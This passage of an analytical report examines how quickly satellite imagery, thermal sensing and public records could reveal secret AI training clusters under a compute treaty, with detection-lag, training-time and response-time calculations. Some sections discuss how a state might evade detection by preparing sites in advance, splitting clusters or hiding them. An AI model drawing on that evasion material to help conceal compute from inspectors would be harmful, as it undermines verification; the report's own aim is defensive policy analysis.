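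| Huawei Horinger | About 0 | 505 | 612 | 107 |
| xAI Colossus 2 | 7 | 175 | 233 | 58 |

An analyst who waited to see cooling equipment in satellite images would have had roughly two to three and a half months of warning before each campus began operating, compared with seven to 20 months from the actual announcements. The satellite estimates could be off by weeks, because the equipment may have arrived before the satellite took the picture and the operating dates are estimates.

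Someone who knew a company's designs might recognize its foundations or steel frames sooner, as Epoch AI did with Amazon's buildings in Mississippi. Without that knowledge, an analyst would mainly have to rule out a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, but that test works best on a finished building. To find data centers sooner, analysts would have to flag sites that were still bare ground, and they would often be wrong.

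### The SMART program

The closest thing to such a search is SMART (Space-based Machine Automated Recognition Technique), a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. SMART paid contractors to build systems for broad-area search. Each system was given only a region and a time period, and had to select its own images and find the heavy construction in them. According to McVicar and colleagues, large industrial and commercial projects counted as correct finds, but single-family homes, sports fields and roads did not.

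The software company Kitware built one of these systems, GeoWATCH. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system searched several large regions using almost eight years of images from three families of satellites.

In the first pass, at ten-meter resolution, a neural network scores every location for signs of construction. GeoWATCH then outlines the high-scoring areas and discards any smaller than 7,200 square meters, about the size of a soccer field, or larger than eight square kilometers. The upper limit could exclude some large AI campuses. Hyperion's original site covers about nine square kilometers, so GeoWATCH would have discarded it if Meta had cleared it all as one patch.

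The second pass uses images at about two-meter resolution to redraw the boundary of each remaining candidate and label each stage as "site preparation" or "active construction". The start date is the date of the first image labeled "site preparation".

An outside evaluator scored GeoWATCH on regions hidden from its developers, using F1, which combines the share of real sites that a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Crall and colleagues plot F1 rising over 18 months of work, but they don't report the error in the start dates, which is needed to estimate the detection lag.

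The way GeoWATCH prepares its images also makes it slow. Its best first-pass model combined all of a satellite's images from one year into a single picture by taking the median value of each pixel. If the images are spread evenly over the year, the median shows bare ground only if more than half of the images do. A field cleared in March would appear in that year's picture, which is complete at the end of December, but one cleared in September would not appear until the following year's. The delay from clearing to a usable picture would be roughly six to 18 months.

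At Colossus 2, the picture for 2025 would have been complete 73 days after Epoch AI's date for the first cluster.

Crall and colleagues found that averaging images over each year was important for good results. They were mapping construction over several past years, so they didn't need a fast method. Someone who wanted early warning could average a month of images instead, but would have fewer clear images and would probably get more errors.

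The later SMART work has not settled how fast a search could be. McVicar and colleagues describe BlackSky's construction model, which was trained on the program's data and outlined sites in Jacksonville, Florida, and Christchurch, New Zealand. They report that it detects every major phase, including land clearing, but they give no scores. The model also uses images from the beginning, middle and end of a period together, so it can outline a bare field correctly because later images show the building that went up there. An analyst watching a new site would not have those later images.

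In *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) aim to use a language model to explain what is being built. They turned SMART's labels into questions and answers about 21,837 Sentinel-2 images, but have not yet published final results. Their examples of possible answers describe an early site as the "beginning construction of a large site" and only a completed building as "likely a data center".

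### Recognizing finished data centers

Software does better with finished buildings. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published the code for a classifier that identifies whether a building in a satellite image is a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier found every site in his sample that used more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. It missed all four smaller sites, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

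They think cooling explains the difference. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above five to ten megawatts, and they would look odd beside a building of about 2,000 square meters, which is enough for 10,000 chips. A one-megawatt data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A 0.1-megawatt facility fits in a 12-meter container.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the ten-megawatt limit rests on a single study, and they don't say how many larger sites the sample contained. If there were ten, a classifier that misses a quarter of large data centers would still have about a one in 20 chance of finding them all. If there were 50, a perfect score would be much stronger evidence. They also don't give a false-alarm rate, so nobody can tell how the classifier would perform in a search of a whole country.

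The classifier's results contain no dates, so they don't show how soon after construction starts it could recognize a site. If the classifier relies on cooling equipment, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, it would probably give about as much warning as shown in the last column of the table above.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer image models could sort 18,756 images of infrastructure, at ten-meter resolution, into types such as airports, power plants and data centers. Data centers were one of the easiest types to identify, with an F1 score of 77.6%. Many of the power facilities were much harder, with scores between 27.5% and 46.2%, which weakens the case for using substations as a clue in free images.

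The score for data centers is encouraging, but the test was easier than a real search. Each picture was centered on a known facility, and the types did not include warehouses or factories, which analysts are most likely to confuse with data halls.

### A thousand false alarms

AI campuses are rare among construction sites, so even an accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose builders start 100,000 projects in a region each year, and 100 of them are AI campuses. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 sites raises 999 false alarms. Even if it finds every campus, only 100 of its 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

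An error rate of 1% would be very good. Kashyap and Wasu (2026), in *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection*, used simple methods to decide whether buildings had changed between two images of the same place, and were wrong about 17% of the time. Answering "no change" every time would have been wrong for 36% of the pairs. Kashyap and Wasu also warn that an image can show that something changed but not whether anyone planned or permitted it.

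Checking more often produces more false alarms. The figure of 999 is based on one check per site per year. If the detector checks every site monthly and its mistakes are independent, an ordinary site has an 11% chance of being flagged at least once during the year, and the total rises to about 11,350. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because a detector that mistakes a warehouse for a data center in May will probably do so again in June. The true number would therefore lie between these two figures.

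I don't think a thousand false alarms a year would be fatal.

All 1,099 alarms come to about 21 a week, which a small team could check. A sharp image of each site might cost about $1,000, or $1.1 million for the whole list. But the image usually wouldn't show whether the site was a data center, because a field that will become a data hall looks much like one that will become a warehouse. If each case stayed open for 500 days, until the equipment arrived, the team would be watching about 1,500 sites at any one time.

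Setting a minimum size would reduce false alarms. Suppose that only 2,000 of the 100,000 projects cover more than half a square kilometer, and that 90 of the AI campuses are among them. At the same error rate, the detector would then raise about 19 false alarms a year. The error rate would probably rise, because other very large projects are harder than houses to tell apart from AI campuses, and the detector would miss the ten smaller campuses. Still, this search looks workable for the largest campuses on open land.

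### Tracking or discovery?

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are better suited to tracking the construction of a known data center than to finding a new one. It says that finding even the largest sites from scratch may not be feasible, because their buildings can be too generic. It calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present", because a model would need a great many training images and would still have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

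Clymer's classifier already existed, but it only had to recognize data centers in a labeled sample, whereas a search has to find them among every building in a region. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming the results with other evidence.

The Federation of American Scientists also cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a building or how much power they use. This is a good reason not to estimate computing capacity from images alone, but it matters less for a search, which only has to find the building. A search would also not establish who uses the site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as acknowledging that it may not know this even after a perfect analysis.

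The best precedent for automated search is *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), which maps commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines around the world, with construction dates going back to October 2017. The project trained its models on examples from OpenStreetMap, a public map, and used a second model to remove false alarms. The paper reports that this filtering takes a lot of labor. Solar panels and wind turbines are also easier to recognize than data halls. The project worked out the construction dates afterward from old images, so the map doesn't show how soon anyone could have found a new solar farm.

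A satellite alarm would be most useful combined with public records. The alarm gives analysts a location, so they can check one county's deeds and permits instead of searching hundreds of files as Cleanview's researchers did. If the owner of an American campus had filed revealing documents that nobody had read, an alarm could cut the detection lag from months to weeks.

Satellite search would help much less where the records are private. At Ajman, for example, an alert in May 2024 would have led analysts only to the two unexplained construction yards.

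### Heat

Thermal images record the heat a site gives off, so they mostly show whether it is running. The company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026, with pixels as small as 3.5 meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that changes in heat often reveal, days or weeks before a public announcement, that a site is running. That may be useful to investors, but if analysts first identify a site by the heat of its chips, the chips are already running, so the warning time is zero at best.

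Detecting a site's heat could still give analysts warning of its later phases. An analyst who first noticed Colossus 2 when its first cluster started would have done so before xAI installed most of the computing capacity it had in place by June 2026.

The main use of thermal images is to correct the date of first operation. At the Vineland campus in New Jersey, a 50-megawatt building had a reported startup date of October 2025. Drone images from March 9, 2026, showed all its rooftop cooling equipment in place, but SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concluded from a thermal review that the building was not operating. An analyst who trusted the reported date would have been wrong by at least four months, and the finished equipment would have seemed to support that date.

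Thermal satellites are badly suited to searching for unknown sites. One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometers, so covering Indiana would take almost 5,900 of them. Clouds block thermal infrared as well as visible light, although SatVu advertises monitoring regardless of the weather. Heat also doesn't show whether a data center contains AI chips. For example, the data center in SatVu's (2025) demonstration thermal image belongs to a bitcoin mining company in Rockdale, Texas.

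### Buildings that already exist

A search for cleared land won't find a campus inside an old factory. At Colossus 1, which is in an old factory in Memphis, the first visible sign of work was a new road, and SMART's rules didn't count roads as heavy construction. GeoWATCH also rejects any site where it detects neither site preparation nor active construction, so it would probably have missed the factory.

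An analyst could instead look for new equipment beside existing buildings, but would need sharp, recent images of every large factory and warehouse in the region. Looking for cooling towers would not narrow the list much. They are unusual beside small buildings, but 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

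Rows of gas turbines are more unusual, but even an analyst watching the Colossus 1 factory for them would have detected the site at most a few days before the public announcement, because the first turbines arrived that same month.

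## How quickly would a treaty need to detect a new cluster?

Inspectors would have to find a secret cluster early enough to confirm what it is and have it shut down before it finishes a forbidden training run. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size of Colossus 1, such a run could take from seven hours to nine and a half months, depending on the treaty's limit. If the limit is strict, nearly all the time available for detection is during construction.

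No treaty limiting AI training appears to be in force or under formal negotiation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, but acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

### The nuclear deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already works to detection deadlines. The 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary sets three "timeliness detection goals" based on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

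| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, in fresh compounds such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The IAEA assumes the worst case, in which the state already has every plant it needs, has practiced on dummy parts, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Only the conversion remains, so the deadline should be about as long as that takes.

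The IAEA's one-month detection goal is longer than the conversion time for the most dangerous materials. A state that diverted plutonium metal could have its weapon parts ready in ten days, almost three weeks before the deadline. Transport and final assembly, which the conversion time leaves out, would use up some of that gap. A one-month goal also doesn't guarantee detection within a month. When inspectors check a plant's material accounts, the IAEA counts a 90% chance of detection as "high" and a 20% chance as "low".

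These deadlines determine how often inspectors visit plants they already know about. A secret AI campus is more like an undeclared nuclear plant. The IAEA had to strengthen its system in the 1990s after the discovery of nuclear activities at undeclared locations in several states. A state under full safeguards must now report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. According to the 2022 IAEA glossary, an undeclared facility can still be under construction, so a state can break the rules before any nuclear material reaches the site.

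The 2022 edition also describes detection time as the time available to detect a step on the path to a weapon, such as the time from diversion to the end of the path. For a secret AI cluster, the path would run from the start of construction to a trained model.

### The AI version

Suppose that outsiders identify a site L days after the start of works. Governments then need C days to confirm what it is and R days to respond and stop it. Meanwhile the builder needs B days to reach first operation and T more days to complete the forbidden run. The response comes in time if

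L + C + R < B + T

Since the warning time W is B − L, this is the same as C + R < W + T, so confirmation and response together must take less time than the warning time and the training run combined. The treaty's timeliness goal, the longest acceptable detection lag, would be just under B + T − C − R.

In the hypothetical example from the first section, outsiders identified a campus on day 120 and its chips started on day 360. If the forbidden run takes 29 days, governments have 269 days to confirm the finding and act on it before the run ends.

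A treaty could also ban unreported construction. A state that did not report a project would then be in breach from the first day of construction, and other governments could object to a half-built shell without having to show what it was for. But the deadline for stopping the run would stay the same, because the ban would not change when the builder finished.

It matters whether T ends when the run crosses the legal limit or when the model is finished. A state that wanted a run a thousand times over the limit would cross it within hours but still be far from finishing the model. Inspectors who arrived a week later could not prevent the violation, but they could prevent most of the training. They would still prefer to arrive before training started, because the state could keep copies of a partly trained model.

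The inequality is much harder to satisfy at a campus that already exists. If a state misuses chips it has declared, B is zero and the lag counts from the start of the run, so detection, confirmation and response must all fit within T. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first, rather than periodic visits.

### How long a forbidden run takes

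The training time depends on the number of chips, their speed and how much of that speed the software can use. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put 2,048 H100s at about 2.03 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second, or close to 10¹⁵ each. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose the run achieves 40% of that speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would then perform

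100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

At that rate, 10²⁴ operations take 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. Reaching a limit ten times higher takes ten times as long.

The proposed limits on training runs differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban above 10²⁵, while *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) propose one above 10²⁷.

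| Operations | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1.1 million H100s | Who would ban larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 38 minutes | Scher and colleagues |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 2.9 days | 6 hours | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| 10²⁶ | 289 days | 29 days | 2.6 days | — |
| 10²⁷ | 7.9 years | 289 days | 26 days | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre |

The largest cluster in the table is the size of Colossus 2, and the smallest is about the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate satellite detection starts to fail.

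With a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵, training on the two larger clusters adds at most three days to a build that usually takes a year or more. A limit of 10²⁷ gives inspectors more than nine extra months to detect a cluster the size of Colossus 1, but less than four extra weeks for one the size of Colossus 2.

A limit of 10²⁴ operations would ban some well-known models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. 100,000 H100s could do that much computation in 28 hours. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

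The 40% figure is an assumption. At 50%, which Scher and colleagues use to estimate the cost of training on newer chips, all the times in the table would be a fifth shorter. Breakdowns would lengthen them. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour.

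Hiding a cluster could slow a training run further. Teague and colleagues considered a run on 100,000 H100s in sealed capsules on the seabed. Power and cooling seemed manageable, but technicians could not reach the hardware to reseat a connector or clean a fiber. The builder would need a great many spare parts and connections, and would still fall well behind schedule. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely hide its cluster underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Technicians could still work at such a site, so there is less reason to expect a slower run.

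### Limits on the cluster itself

Some proposals also limit the size or speed of a cluster, so training time matters less. Koopmanschap and Barten report that *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations per second and *Keep the Future Human* sets the limit at 10²⁰. If these limits refer to peak speed, they correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The lower limit would make a copy of Colossus 1 illegal as soon as it was switched on, whatever it was computing.

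A cap on cluster size would also slow any secret training run by a state that obeyed the cap. With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take almost eight years, so even slow inspectors would have time to catch it.

Scher and colleagues would go much further and ban any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would also only have to show that the chips were there, which would probably be much faster than showing what the chips had computed.

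Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments would have to keep lowering a treaty's limit on training operations, because as training methods improve, a developer can get a better model from the same number of operations. Lowering the limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ operations would cut the time 100,000 H100s need to reach it from 289 days to 29.

### Confirming and responding

Identifying a cluster is only the first step. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 US government assessment of the nuclear arms treaty START. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. These correspond roughly to L, C and R.

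How long confirmation takes depends partly on who has to cooperate. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods into those that need no help from the suspected state, those that need its permission, and those that need help from chipmakers. An on-site inspection is the most direct way to confirm a suspicion, but it needs the state's permission.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an idea of how long that could take. Any party can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another party's territory. The convention requires at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, gives the host up to 108 hours after that to let them into the site, and limits the inspection to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. These periods add up to eight and a half days, and the final report can take another 30 days, so C would be between about nine and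 39 days. This estimate is optimistic because it allows no time for a government to decide whether to make the request, and no one is publicly known to have used the procedure. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, allows a single inspection to continue for up to 130 days.

The host could also refuse access. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that a treaty could define refusal itself as a violation and presume that the state had something to hide, as happens in nuclear inspections. A state could then no longer gain time just by refusing access.

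R is much harder to estimate. At a monitored facility, the operator can cut power to all the chips from one point, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, so stopping a run could take minutes. At a secret site, the state that broke the treaty controls the switch, and other governments would have to persuade or force it to stop.

The nuclear record on this is discouraging. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council in February 2006, three and a half years later. That delay was longer than most of the training runs in the table, even though outsiders had found the site while it was still under construction, which is when parties to an AI treaty would hope to find a new cluster.

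Parties to an AI treaty could respond faster if they agreed on the response in advance. Suppose R is one week in that case and three months if they have to negotiate. These are guesses, since none of the treaties above sets a time for the response. Adding the range for C gives a total of 16 days in the fast case and 129 in the slow one. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the table shows the latest day outsiders could identify the site and still leave time to stop the run.

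| Limit (operations) | Fast case, C + R = 16 days | Slow case, C + R = 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 16 days before first operation | 129 days before |
| 10²⁵ | 13 days before | 126 days before |
| 10²⁶ | 13 days after | 100 days before |
| 10²⁷ | 273 days after | 160 days after |

These are the closest AI equivalents of the IAEA's goals. They are measured from first operation, so they don't depend on how long the campus took to build. Under the strictest limits, about ten weeks of warning, roughly what Colossus 1 gave, would be enough in the fast case but not the slow case. With that much warning, speeding up the response would help as much as finding the site earlier, and it might be easier.

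### Deadlines in the verification proposals

There seems to be no accepted deadline for detecting a secret AI cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of eight proposals lists their methods and computing limits but gives no detection time in days. The proposals include those of Baker and colleagues and of Harack and colleagues (2025), who combine inspections with satellites, aerial surveillance and whistleblower protections. Shavit (2023), whom the survey also cites, proposed tracking chips from the factory and rerunning declared training runs to check them. The survey treats detection as the end of the process and does not specify a response.

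Baker and colleagues come closest to giving a length of time, because they want to oversee the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. How long a violation lasts depends on the number of chips, so slow detection methods may work against a small cluster but miss a large one's training run. The roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations that 5,000 H100s perform in three months would take 100,000 H100s four and a half days. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images and open-source information below their six main methods, which include monitoring devices on chips, whistleblowers and national intelligence.

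*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to track chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". One reason it gives is that better distributed training could let many separate sites work as one, perhaps with as few as 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would match Colossus 1. Each would use only about five megawatts, and the satellite classifier missed every site in its sample in that range.

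Gan, an economist, calculates a deadline using a model in which two rival countries pause AI development and one secretly resumes. The other country has to notice and restart its own program before the cheater catches up, but it doesn't have to stop the cheating.

At the start of the pause, a country that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower makes about 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries' computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. If the follower started cheating after a year and the leader noticed ten months later, the leader would have lost its lead despite meeting a one-year detection goal.

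The model also shows how much depends on the required chance of detection. With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, a 32% chance of being caught within the 12 months is enough to make cheating unattractive, even though the average time to detection is then 31 months. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reach the IAEA's "high" level of 90%, the average detection time τ would have to satisfy

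1 − e^(−w/τ) = 0.9

where w is the catch-up time. That gives an average of 5.2 months at the start of the pause and 2.5 months after two years. Gan describes his inputs as illustrative, and in this example he assumes that a country can restart its program instantly. Any delay in restarting would have to come out of w.

Tracking chips could warn inspectors of a new cluster earlier than watching for construction. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden clusters only when the treaty began, because no new chips could reach a secret site later. The remaining danger would be chips sold before then. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the data Koopmanschap and Barten use, 15.7 million have a known owner, and they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing. A hidden copy of Colossus 1 would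 need only a tenth of that million. If its builder had to take declared chips instead, inspectors who counted them regularly might notice the shortfall before anyone cleared land.

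## Would a build of a few months outrun detection?

A company that already has a building, chips and generators can get an AI data center running in about four months, as xAI did in Memphis. Whether governments could stop such a build in time depends as much on how fast they respond as on how soon someone identifies the site. In the last section's slow case, confirming and responding to a finding takes 129 days, so governments would be a week too late to stop a 122-day build even if an analyst identified the site on the day work began.

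### What a fast build needs

xAI saved time by starting with an empty factory, but builders on open land are getting faster too. SpaceX's AI campus at Starbase, Texas, is the quickest recent example. *83 дня вместо нескольких лет* (2026) describes images of a 444-acre plot that was empty on September 4, 2026, and had several large buildings on it by November 26, 83 days later. The headline credits SpaceX with having built a data center with its own 750-megawatt power plant in that time, which goes much too far. According to TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center*, SpaceX was still seeking approval for the plant's 35 gas turbines, and neither article mentions any working chips. If the buildings had roofs by November 26, Epoch AI's usual 150-day allowance for fitting them out would bring the total to 233 days, the same as Colossus 2.

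Meta saves time on the building itself by using tents, an approach SemiAnalysis traces to xAI's example. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reports that Meta started five tents of about 125,000 square feet each in New Albany, Ohio, between April and June 2026, and that all five are already standing. The first five permanent buildings there took two to three years. But a Chinese summary of SemiAnalysis's research, 许's *SemiAnalysis：AWS、Meta推行“模块化”数据中心*, reports eight tents finished between July 2025 and April 2026. Either the two sources are counting different tents, or the permits Cleanview used are dated later than the work.

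Meta's head of data centers, Rachel Peterson, wrote that the company could now deploy new data centers in months rather than years, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). Meta can put up the tents that quickly, but it can't yet deploy the data centers inside them as fast, since some of the New Albany tents have had to wait for power.

Factory-made modules shorten the work inside the building. SemiAnalysis estimates that they cut the whole build by about 36%, or seven to nine months, according to 许. That implies a conventional build of 19 to 25 months and a modular one of 12 to 16, so a builder using modules alone would still need far more than four months. Installing the electrical and mechanical equipment in a 50-megawatt hall normally takes about 12,000 hours of on-site work per megawatt, with about 300 skilled workers in the building at the peak. Modules reduce the work to 4,500 hours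 per megawatt. If all 300 people worked 40 hours a week throughout, they would need 50 weeks without modules and about 19 with them.

SemiAnalysis' *The Wild Wild West of Lego Datacenters* predicts that modular designs will make up at least 30% of all running capacity by the end of 2028. Fast builds may therefore become more common, although a shortage of electricians could slow them.

Faster structural work doesn't always make the whole project much faster. In Pohang, South Korea, Hyundai Engineering & Construction is assembling a 40-megawatt AI data center entirely from precast concrete, which it expects to cut the structural work from about a year to two months. The company also overlapped design, permitting and site preparation. Even so, it plans for the project to take 16.5 months from June 2026, which would be a Korean record, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai E&C races to build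 Korea's 1st AI-dedicated data center* (2026).

Suppliers promise much shorter times for the last steps. Nvidia claims its factory-assembled containers, which hold chips, cabling and cooling pipes, can cut deployment from six months to 14 days. TechRadar's *Nvidia reveals its mega DSX POD modular 'AI factory'* notes that this assumes a site with power, cooling and networking already in place. Deliveries start only in early 2027, so nobody has tested the claim. Nvidia and the equipment maker Vertiv give a more cautious estimate of 45 days in DQ Channels' *Vertiv and NVIDIA target faster AI factory deployment with integrated design*, but they based it on their own model rather than a completed project.

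| Step | Usual time | Fastest figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete structure | About a year | Two months | Hyundai's plan for Pohang |
| Preparing a hall for servers | Up to 15 weeks | Two to three weeks | Amazon's modular design |
| Deploying power, cooling and other infrastructure | 90 days | 45 days | Vertiv and Nvidia's model |
| Deploying AI equipment at a prepared site | Six months | 14 days | Nvidia's claim |
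| Gas power plant | 18 to 24 months | About a year | Williams's plants in Ohio |

Building the power supply is the slowest step and takes much longer than putting up a tent. The pipeline company Williams builds gas plants for Meta in Ohio, and its spokesperson told Reuters that similar plants take 18 to 24 months, according to The Standard's *Fast tracked power plants fuel AI boom with little public scrutiny*. Cleanview reports that Williams started the two 200-megawatt plants for the New Albany tents about a year ago and has nearly finished them, which is quick for a power plant.

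Builders also need turbines and gas. Floodlight reports that data centers rushing to build their own power plants have created yearslong backlogs for turbines. SemiAnalysis' *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* reports that one Oracle site has slipped to 2029 because it has no gas pipeline and therefore faces burdensome regulation.

xAI avoided the wait by renting. In September 2025, about 400 of the 600 megawatts of turbines owned by the rental company Solaris were serving xAI, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. With one customer using two-thirds of the fleet, few other builders could have done the same at that moment. xAI also had chips allocated to it by Nvidia, though it still had to raise the money for many of them. A builder who lacked the shell, the turbines or the chips would probably need closer to a year.

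### Which builds leave enough time

Confirming and responding took 16 days in the last section's fast case and 129 days in its slow case. The last two columns of the table subtract these times from the warning time, so a negative number there means that governments would act only after the chips had started running. All figures are in days.

| Case | Build time | Detection lag | Warning time | Left in the fast case | Left in the slow case |
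|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, from Musk's start date | 122 | 33 | 89 | 73 | −40 |
| The same build with Ajman's lag | 122 | 165 | −43 | −59 | −172 |
| A 15-month build with Ajman's lag | 450 | 165 | 285 | 269 | 156 |
| Starbase, if it takes 233 days | 233 | 66 | 167 | 151 | 38 |
| Colossus 2, if found by its cooling units | 233 | 175 | 58 | 42 | −71 |

A 15-month build, about the time SemiAnalysis gives for OpenAI's Abilene campus, leaves enough time in both cases. Colossus 1's 122-day build leaves enough time only if governments respond quickly. If detection took as long as it did for Ajman, outsiders would identify that build 43 days after it started running, too late for any response to prevent the startup.

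If the treaty limits training rather than the cluster, governments also gain the length of the training run as extra time. On 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29 days. That would not be enough in any of the four failures in the table, although Colossus 1 in the slow case would still fall short by only 11 days. A run of 10²⁷ operations takes 289 days, which would be enough in all four. The treaty's limit can therefore matter more than anything analysts do.

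Under the strictest limits, a 122-day build allows a detection lag of up to 106 days in the fast case. In the slow case, someone would have to identify the site before work began, and better satellites wouldn't make that possible if the builder left no earlier sign.

Both lags in the first three rows ended with an announcement, so neither measures how long outsiders take to discover a site that nobody announces. Ajman's 165 days is also a rough estimate.

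The Starbase lag has a similar weakness. CNA's *SpaceX plans $24 billion gas power plant, data center project in Texas* reported the project on November 9 from a public hearing notice, 66 days after the September 4 image of the empty plot. The notice existed because SpaceX had asked the city for a tax abatement, which a secret builder wouldn't do. The true lag could also be shorter, since work may have started after September 4 and someone may have published the plans before CNA did.

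The last row comes closest to an unannounced site. It covers the case where an analyst recognized Colossus 2 only when its cooling units appeared in a satellite image, without the news report that had named the site months earlier. Governments would still have had 42 days to spare in the fast case. That estimate is optimistic, because someone searching for an unknown site might not have had a sharp image of the right warehouse that week.

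### Fast builds and secret builds

xAI built its data center in 122 days, but it built openly, and suppliers competed to help. It rented turbines from a publicly traded company and bought chips from Nvidia, while a business association promoted the project. Under a treaty, governments would be watching those suppliers. A builder who had to acquire 100,000 chips secretly might spend years doing so before starting a 122-day build.

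Large projects are also hard to keep secret because they involve so many people. Epoch AI argues that the usual comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build the atomic bomb, is poor because a gigawatt-scale data center needs thousands of construction workers from many organizations and has large cooling equipment outdoors. That argument is weaker for a smaller cluster such as a copy of Colossus 1, whose computing equipment would draw about a seventh of a gigawatt.

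But a state could prepare the buildings and power in advance and install the chips last. Most of the 122 days would then pass before anything on the site clearly broke a limit on AI chips. If only Vertiv and Nvidia's 45 days remained, identification on the first of those days would leave 29 days to spare in the fast case but come 84 days too late in the slow one. If Nvidia's 14-day claim proved true, even immediate identification would come two days too late in the fast case.

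The cost might not deter a state. Epoch AI estimates that a typical data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At those rates, the buildings, land, power and cooling for a copy of Colossus 1 would cost about $1.9 billion. These facilities would sit idle while the state waited, but the chips, worth about $4.2 billion, could do permitted work elsewhere.

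But preparation also puts the power and cooling equipment that analysts look for on the site long before the chips arrive. A half-empty building with enough power for a small city might go unexplained for a year, which would give outsiders far more time than they had in Memphis. They could use that time only if someone had the right to ask what the building was for and to look inside.

Concealment makes all of this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when a builder actively hides a site, nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider hiding 100,000 difficult. They describe concealment as under-investigated, and their conclusion reflects how little is known about it and doesn't include a probability that a hidden site would stay undetected. Much depends on what intelligence agencies can find by combining their methods, which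 is hard to judge from public information.

A smaller hidden cluster would at least take longer to finish a forbidden training run, which would give inspectors more time unless the treaty's limit was very strict.

### What would buy time

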